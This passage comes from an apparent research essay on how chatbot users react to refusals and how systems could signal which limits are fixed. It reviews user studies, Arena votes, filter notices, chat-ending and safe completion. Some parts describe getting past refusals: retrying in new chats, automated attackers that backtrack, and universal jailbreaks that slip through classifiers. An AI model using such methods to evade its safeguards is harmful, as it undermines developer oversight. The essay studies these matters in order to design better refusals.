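If these results apply to chatbots, a user who believes a refusal is final should start to want the answer less. The firework user might decide that the supplier's instructions are enough. But a user who sees even a small chance of getting the answer might want it more than before the refusal.

In the earlier stopping rule, p × V > c, reactance raises V, the value of an answer. Suppose a refusal raises that value from 10 minutes of the user's time to 15. With five-second retries and the same invented odds as before, the user should stop after 16 refusals instead of 15. If each retry takes a minute, the user should retry three times after the first refusal instead of not at all. Reactance could therefore matter more when retrying takes some effort.

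The user must also believe that the limit is certain. The participants who read about speed limits had no obvious reason to doubt what they read, and they couldn't test it. A chatbot user can test a refusal in seconds and may have seen other refusals reversed. Laurin and colleagues suggest that perceived certainty may matter much more than actual certainty. If so, calling a limit absolute would do little to make users accept it if they had recently got past another limit described the same way.

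### How people rate different kinds of refusal

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways for a chatbot to decline: briefly with no reason, factually, by diverting the user to something else, and by giving an opinion. One study covered technical limits and another covered policy restrictions. People found the brief refusals the most frustrating, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant, but they generally appreciated the diverting ones.

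In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot replies each. The researchers wrote harmless-sounding questions and gave each one an innocent and a harmful motive. For example, a participant asking how to make fire without matches might have to imagine being a camper, or a criminal who wanted to destroy evidence.

They prepared five replies to every question. One answered it in full. A direct refusal only declined, an explained refusal also gave a reason, and a redirection offered related information. The fifth, which they called partial compliance, gave vague general information without saying that anything was left out.

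The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's published estimates. For frustration, a lower number is better.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
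| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Giving a reason made a chatbot's refusal seem much more transparent, by about 1.5 points. It had a smaller effect on how people felt, raising satisfaction by about 0.8 points and lowering frustration by about 0.5.

Redirection did no better than an explanation, although Wester and colleagues had found that people liked being diverted. Redirection may work better when the alternative is useful. Schumpe and Leander argue that a substitute reduces reactance when it serves the same goal as the forbidden option. In one experiment they describe, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after learning of a peaceful but exciting way to pursue their cause. Similarly, the manufacturer's phone number might help someone who needs an ignition figure for a firework, but a link to general safety advice doesn't.

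Participants liked partial compliance more than any other way of withholding an answer, perhaps because many of them didn't notice that anything was missing. When they rated how far each reply had complied with the request, they put partial compliance only 1.3 points below a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a direct refusal. A user who doesn't recognise a refusal hasn't accepted it, and may leave with an incomplete answer or ask again, thinking the chatbot misunderstood.

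Participants in this experiment saw each kind of refusal once, but the woman who complained to Tang and colleagues that soft refusals were "camouflage" had received many of them. People who rate a vague reply highly the first time might resent it once they learn to recognise it.

### Did the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the type of reply matters far more than the user's motive. Differences between the five types explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the motive explained 0.04%. For judgements of how far the chatbot had complied, the figures were 52% and 0.08%. But one of the five types was a full answer, so much of the effect of reply type comes from the difference between getting an answer and not getting one.

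The tiny effect of motive is also misleading, because motive had opposite effects on satisfaction with answers and with refusals. Half of the participants got answers to their innocent requests and refusals for their harmful ones, and the other half got the reverse. Adding up the published estimates for each case shows that people with a harmful motive were more satisfied than people with an innocent motive when they got a direct refusal (by about 0.7 points) or an explained refusal (by about 0.6 points), but less satisfied when they got a full answer (by about 0.3 points). These differences nearly cancel out when averaged over all the replies.

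Zheng and colleagues concluded instead that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They based this on the part of the calculation that tried to separate the effect of a harmful motive from the effect of an inappropriate reply. Their design can't separate the two, because a refusal counted as inappropriate whenever the request was innocent and as appropriate whenever it was harmful. Only the combined estimates are meaningful, and they suggest that people mind a refusal less when they can see that they deserve it.

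The result is plausible, but the participants were only role-playing. Someone who really wants to destroy evidence may be less forgiving. The participants also couldn't reply to the chatbot. Even the last column of the table measures willingness to use the product again, not willingness to give up the request.

### Reasons helped when refusals were rare

People may welcome an explanation less by the fourth refusal. Nahar and colleagues, whose experiment on "I am unable to answer" was described earlier, also tested this. In 18 replies, the system refused some participants twice and others four times. About half of each group got a reason with every refusal, either that there was too little information or that the information conflicted. Another group saw no refusals.

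On a five-point scale, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged 1.23 when refusals were rare and 1.24 when they were frequent. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only to 1.41 when they were frequent, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. It made no difference which of the two reasons the system gave.

People in the frequent group saw each reason twice, so the reasons may have started to look like stock phrases. Or people may have begun to think that a system with so many gaps in its knowledge was not very good. The averages combine all the refusals each person saw, so it is unclear from them whether the first reason worked and later ones didn't.

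Even when reasons helped, they didn't make up for the missing answers. People who saw two explained refusals rated their satisfaction with their 18 replies at 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 for people whose system never refused, even though half of that system's replies were false.

Reasons didn't make refusals seem firmer, either. Participants estimated the AI's confidence in each reply to be about the same whether or not it explained its refusal. Reasons also had no clear effect on participants' overall rating of the system.

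These refusals were about missing knowledge, so users had no rule to object to and no accusation to answer. Participants also couldn't rephrase a question or supply a source. The experiment can show that people disliked a refusal slightly less, but not that they stopped wanting the answer.

### Votes against refusals

People who choose their own questions may react more strongly. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, get replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

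Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest. In a test, the program matched the hand labels for 88% of the replies. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request because of concerns such as safety or the law. In a technical refusal, it cites a limit such as no access to live data. In a disclaimer, it mentions such a concern or limit but tries to answer anyway.

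| Type of reply | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 31% | 39% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. After adjusting for the models involved and features of both replies, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

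Li and colleagues found that current models mostly give ethical reasons when they refuse harmful requests, the kind of reason that did worst in these votes. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the user, while a technical one sounds like an ordinary limit. This fits the anger that some of Tang's interviewees felt when a refusal seemed like a choice.

But some of the difference may come from the quality of the competing model's answer rather than from tone. Suppose a visitor asks for today's gold price, and one model refuses because it has no live data while the other makes up a number. The technical refusal is the better reply, and a careful visitor should vote for it. An ethical refusal seldom has this advantage, because the other model can often answer correctly.

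An ethical refusal that was longer by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values vary) had a 9-point higher chance of winning. One that was closer in meaning to the user's request by one standard deviation had a 1.6-point higher chance. Length had no clear effect on a technical refusal's chance of winning, perhaps because a short one such as "I can't see live prices" already tells the user enough.

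A longer refusal may offer an alternative or include some of what the user wanted, without giving a better reason. Pasch also compared refusals that models wrote in response to different requests, so the requests that got long refusals may have been ones where visitors were more willing to accept a refusal of any length.

The subject of the request mattered too. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 30% of the requests behind the ethical refusals as potentially harmful. Refusals of these requests won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 15% of the time when the request was about illegal activity, but only 5% when it involved sexual or violent content. Visitors seem to have been a little more tolerant of refusals when the danger was obvious, like the people who imagined a harmful motive in the experiment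 by Zheng and colleagues.

These votes are even weaker evidence about persistence than the ratings are. The losing refusal often appears beside an answer from the other model, so the visitor already has what they wanted. Pasch also left out conversations with more than one user message, about 14% of the total, partly to avoid complications such as jailbreak attempts. This made the votes easier to interpret but excluded the people who had tried again.

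### Does a good reason end the matter?

Reasons often make refusals less unpleasant, which supports explaining them in many cases, but these studies don't show that a chatbot should always do so. None of the four chatbot studies tested whether users who understand the reason for a refusal stop asking.

The reason given for a refusal can lead a user to give up or try again. In the stopping rule, p is the chance that another message works. Hearing that the chatbot has no web access lowers p, while hearing that someone might get hurt raises it, because the firework user now knows to mention the permit.

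These effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose 20% of users try again after an unexplained refusal. The chatbot then starts giving its reason, which half of the users can answer. The share who try again rises to 30% among those users and falls to 10% among the rest. The overall share is still 20%, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that reasons have no effect.

Weak evidence from the logs suggests that explanations keep people talking. Kireyev found that the longer refusals from one version of GPT-4 Turbo put off fewer users than the shorter ones, although the difference was uncertain. Pasch found that visitors preferred longer ethical refusals. Longer refusals might therefore be more pleasant and lead to more messages. But users may send some of those messages to accept an alternative the chatbot offered, which would count as giving up the original request.

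A user may also take an explanation as an invitation to argue, because people who give reasons usually expect others to weigh them. The user would be mistaken if the refusal were a hard limit rather than negotiable. In either case, the user could be satisfied with the explanation and still not consider the matter closed.

Reasons may work worst on the people who most want an answer. Schumpe and Leander describe a pilot study in which researchers pointed out the harm in a behaviour to people who engaged in it. Weakly committed people became less willing to continue, while strongly committed people became more willing. This was only a pilot, but in the speed-limit study too, only frequent drivers reacted to how certain the law was.

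Like the people who seldom drove, participants in most chatbot experiments tend to have little at stake. Nahar and colleagues chose the questions their participants saw, and Zheng and colleagues supplied both the questions and the motives. Someone who has to set off real fireworks on Saturday may respond to the same polite explanation by writing a longer message.

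## How could a system show which limits are fixed?

If no message can change a refusal, a chatbot could say so and spare the firework user from writing that longer message. If one more fact would settle the matter, the chatbot could ask for it. Developers already use some designs like these, but the evidence on how they affect users' beliefs is mostly indirect.

### Saying whether context would help

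The simplest design adds a sentence to the refusal, such as "Nothing you add in this chat will change the answer" or "The answer depends on what the fireworks are for." If users believe it, the first message should lead them to stop or look elsewhere, and the second should prompt them to state their purpose. Believing that a limit is certain may also make people want the answer less, as the experiments by Laurin and colleagues suggest.

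But the model may be wrong about itself. Gondil found that this was most common with borderline requests, where users most need guidance.

A label can avoid this problem by describing the developer's rule instead of predicting the model's behaviour. "The rules here don't allow this for any user" can be true even if the model sometimes breaks the rule. Software could match the request to a list of rules and attach the label, so that the model doesn't have to make one up, though the match could be wrong. If another rule would still block the request, the label shouldn't state that a new fact will help, as Arunkumar V's housing case showed.

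### Asking before refusing

The system might ask the firework user a question instead of refusing: "Did you buy these fireworks, or are you making them?" The user then knows that the answer is still open and which fact it depends on, so they have less reason to give up or try new wordings at random.

Tang and colleagues recommend something similar for mental health support. The chatbot and the user would work out in stages what the user means before the chatbot refuses. The idea came from users and mental health professionals. But the researchers showed their interviewees six prepared recommendations, which may have steered their answers, and didn't test a chatbot that worked this way.

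A dishonest user can also learn from a question what to claim. OpenAI warns that people often disguise harmful goals as security research or coursework. Suppose 1,000 people ask about fireworks, ten of them with a harmful purpose, and all 1,000 give an innocent explanation. Their explanations don't distinguish the ten from the rest. The developer still has to decide whether the benefit to 990 people justifies helping the other ten, and that decision will differ between requests about a firework's burn time and requests about a weapon that could kill thousands.

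Clarifying questions therefore suit requests where the developer can tolerate some users lying. For other requests, the system would refuse whatever the user answered, so asking would only raise the user's hopes. The Taiwanese bank's customers often left when an added explanation didn't help.

### Marking a filter's work

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with separate filters, called classifiers, for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

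Users can see from the notice that Fable 5 didn't write the reply, so they have no reason to argue with Fable 5's ethics or judge its abilities by the answer. Without a notice, a user might blame their own wording for a weaker reply.

Anthropic left out the notice for some requests about developing advanced AI. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed these silent downgrades only in a 319-page safety document. Researchers protested, and the day after the launch Anthropic promised to make every downgrade visible and to give a reason to developers who use the model through its programming interface. The protest shows that some expert users cared about the missing notice, but nobody measured whether notices stop people from arguing or retrying.

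A notice also can't show whether the filter was right. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers cautious and admitted that they would catch harmless requests, so a nurse with a medical question could see the same notice as someone planning a poisoning. A better notice would name the subject, state that the filter makes mistakes and include a way to report them. The developer can also make the filter more accurate. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of the next version, reports that the latest biology safeguards intervened 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than the safeguards at Fable 5's launch.

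### Stating limits in advance

Tang's participants wanted chatbots to disclose important limits early, because people form expectations long before their first refusal. The professionals warned that people may expect support a chatbot isn't designed to give. Someone who knows in advance that a chatbot will respond to a crisis with a phone number can decide whether to confide in it. Similarly, a shop's chatbot could open with "I can help with orders and returns only," and the firework user would probably take the question elsewhere.

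The Taiwanese bank's records offer some indirect support, because its chatbot rarely failed when customers used buttons that showed what it could do. But buttons also restrict what people can ask, which goes further than telling them about a limit.

Few people will read a long list of limits, and almost nobody will see a disclosure on one page of a 319-page document. Lists also go out of date. For example, Fable 5.1 can search for flaws in software, which Anthropic hadn't allowed on Fable 5, but its safeguards still redirect requests for code that exploits them. A short statement in the product, updated with each version, would work better than a complete list that users have to find.

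### Ending the conversation

A closed chat looks like the firmest refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company gave the models the ability to end chats mainly as a precaution, in case they have welfare that matters. Anthropic wants Claude to end a chat only if the user asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation. Claude should not end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

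When a system ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Ending the chat therefore stops the argument without showing whether the limit is fixed. It may also help a persistent user, since WildChat users who retried in both the old conversation and a new one got past refusals more often in the new one.

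The feature that lets Claude end conversations is hard to trigger. A reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude kept chatting.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested what happens when models can leave conversations more freely. The researchers gave models a tool for leaving, a phrase that would end the chat, or a direct question about whether they wanted to leave. Three open models continued real conversations from public logs and left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and method. The researchers estimated that the rate in real use would likely be lower, at 0.06% to 7%, because some departures were mistakes and the models were continuing chats that another model had begun.

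Leaving was a poor sign of a refusal. Models left without refusing in up to an estimated 13% of the real conversations. In a separate set of test prompts, a model's refusal rate didn't predict how often it left. Jailbreak texts tended to make two models refuse less but leave more, and one model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Most of this evidence comes from small models without Anthropic's last-resort rule. Still, if a chatbot can leave for so many reasons, a user can't infer from a closed chat that they have reached a fixed limit.

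Closing a chat can also feel like abandonment. Users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot complained that it ended conversations too often, and Ensign and colleagues think this was because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies. Claude's instructions reduce this risk by requiring an explicit warning first. The warning could also tell users whether the same rule will apply in a new chat, since closing the chat doesn't make that clear.

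### Partial answers and the missing boundary

Safe completion, the training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, makes replies more useful but can make limits harder to see. The model learns to choose between three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and an alternative. During later training, software scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), then multiplies the scores to get the reward:

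r = h × s

In an invented example, a dangerous full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous detail but directs the user to a better source might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to offer whatever help it safely can.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points more often when it was harmful. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of cases and o3 in 32%. GPT-5 was more capable overall, so OpenAI also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety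 method. Reviewers preferred the safe-completion version by a similar margin, 53% to 30%, and rated the two about equally safe.

These tests didn't measure whether people noticed what a reply had left out, and participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues may often have missed such omissions. Reviewers saw two replies side by side, which makes an omission easier to spot than it would be for a ChatGPT user, who sees only one. OpenAI's four-point helpfulness scale gave a hard refusal the lowest score, for providing "no value", but a plain "no" has some value for a user who wants to know where the limit lies, like the woman who preferred refusals she could recognise.

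A partial answer can still make its limit clear. OpenAI's paper includes GPT-5's reply to a detailed technical question about igniting fireworks. GPT-5 lists what it won't provide, explains that the details could enable harm, suggests asking the manufacturer for its data, and offers to draft a checklist of questions. This reply is far more informative than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

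This also matters for the firework user, who plans to mention a permit. Even in its section for people working on "a permitted, professional display", GPT-5's reply directs them to the manufacturer instead of giving figures. One reply can't show what GPT-5 would do if a user described a real permit. But it suggests that mentioning one may get the user better guidance, though not the figures, because GPT-5's training focuses on what the reply could enable.

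When OpenAI put the same technical question to o3 in two wordings, o3 answered one in full and refused the other. A user who saw both replies would learn that the refusal depended on phrasing. Rewording should have less effect if a model judges mainly by the content of its own reply, even if a partial answer makes the limit less obvious.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. A developer could get much of the same benefit by requiring every partial answer to open with one sentence about what it omits. Some users would like the reply less, but they would know that the omission was deliberate.

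### Limits that open outside the chat

Some limits cannot be changed by anything a user types in the chat but are looser for certain organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas.

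Suppose a hospital researcher asks Fable 5.2 for help with a protein and a safeguard blocks the request. Explaining the work shouldn't lift the block, but applying for access might. "I can't" would be misleading, because the same model can do the work for an approved user. A truthful notice would be "This isn't available on your account, but research organisations can apply for access." A researcher who believed this would probably stop rephrasing the request and either apply or use another tool.

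An application also lets the developer check facts, which it can't do by asking a clarifying question in a chat. Anyone can type that they work at a hospital, but proving it to a reviewer is harder. However, requiring an application shuts out legitimate users who don't qualify or can't wait. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. The limit would have been as firm for a student abroad with a harmless question as for an attacker.

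Fewer people need to apply if the ordinary version is less restrictive. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on one test of scientific tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Security teams can also apply for looser cyber safeguards on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The same page compares Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, whose name suggests that OpenAI also separates specialist from general use, but the comparison doesn't cover who can get access.

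### What disclosure costs

A signal that helps honest users find a limit can also help people who want to get past it. In one test of Fable 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had 400 turns and restarted or backtracked whenever a safeguard blocked it. Such an attacker can see from a visible block that it should change course, but it may not notice a quietly weakened answer.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid its safeguard on AI development so that it could release it quickly. People can probe visible safeguards, the company explained, so those have to be robust, which takes time. It could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Visible safeguards may therefore block more honest users by mistake. Anthropic still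 concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should know which safeguards exist and why.

The firework user needs to know whether more context could help and where else to look, but not which phrase triggered a filter. Telling users that nothing they add will change a hard limit gives an attacker very little useful information. Explaining a negotiable refusal is riskier, because a user who learns which fact is missing can make it up. Developers can therefore be most open about hard limits, which they most want to protect, as long as they don't reveal how they enforce them.

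The other danger is that a limit described as absolute may give way. Suppose a user is 95% sure that a chatbot's "never" labels are reliable, meaning that a labelled limit gives way once in 1,000 tries. If the labels are unreliable, a limit gives way once in ten. After seeing one labelled limit fail, the user's confidence that the labels are reliable should drop to:

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

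A user would have to see about 44 refusals in a row to return to the original 95%, and few would see that many. The numbers are invented, but whenever people expect labelled limits to hold, one failure will change that expectation much more than one success.

Developers can't rule out such failures. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after one jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls, Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. At a 99% block rate, ten in 1,000 attempts would still get through.

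A label should describe the rule without promising perfect enforcement. If a chatbot says "I will never answer this" and then answers, it has made a false statement, whereas "The rules don't allow this for anyone" is still true after the chatbot breaks the rule. Some users will lose trust either way, so developers should reserve the strongest wording for a short list of limits they enforce especially well.

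### One refusal, worded three ways

Suppose the firework user asks a chatbot how much energy it takes to ignite a particular firework. The table gives a truthful reply for each of three invented situations.

| Why the chatbot doesn't answer | What it could say |
|---|---|
| Hard limit: the developer forbids ignition figures for all users | "I won't give ignition figures. That rule applies to everyone, so a permit or a different explanation won't change it. The manufacturer can give you the figure, and I can help you write to them." |
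| Missing context: the developer allows the figure for shop-bought fireworks only | "I need to know whether this is a shop-bought firework. If it is, tell me the product name and I can give you the figure. I can't help with homemade ones." |
| Missing capability: the figure is in an online data sheet, and web search is off | "I don't have this figure, and I can't look it up because web search is off. Turn it on or paste in the data sheet, and I can find it for you." |

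The hard-limit reply rules out the permit because this user was about to mention it. It gives the user somewhere else to go, but doesn't suggest that the chatbot would help if it could.

In the missing-context reply, the chatbot names one fact and says how its response will depend on it. A user could lie and say that a homemade firework came from a shop, so this wording makes sense only if the developer accepts that risk. Otherwise, the rule is a hard limit and the chatbot shouldn't ask.

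"I can't" is accurate in the missing-capability reply because the chatbot lacks web search, which the user can turn on without justifying their purpose. The reply would be misleading if the developer also banned ignition figures. The user would turn on web search and ask again, then be refused under a rule that the chatbot could have mentioned the first time.

If a separate filter removed the answer, the model may not have access to the reason, and none of these replies would be truthful. The software could instead display "An automatic filter stopped this reply. It sometimes makes mistakes, and we can't tell whether more detail would help."
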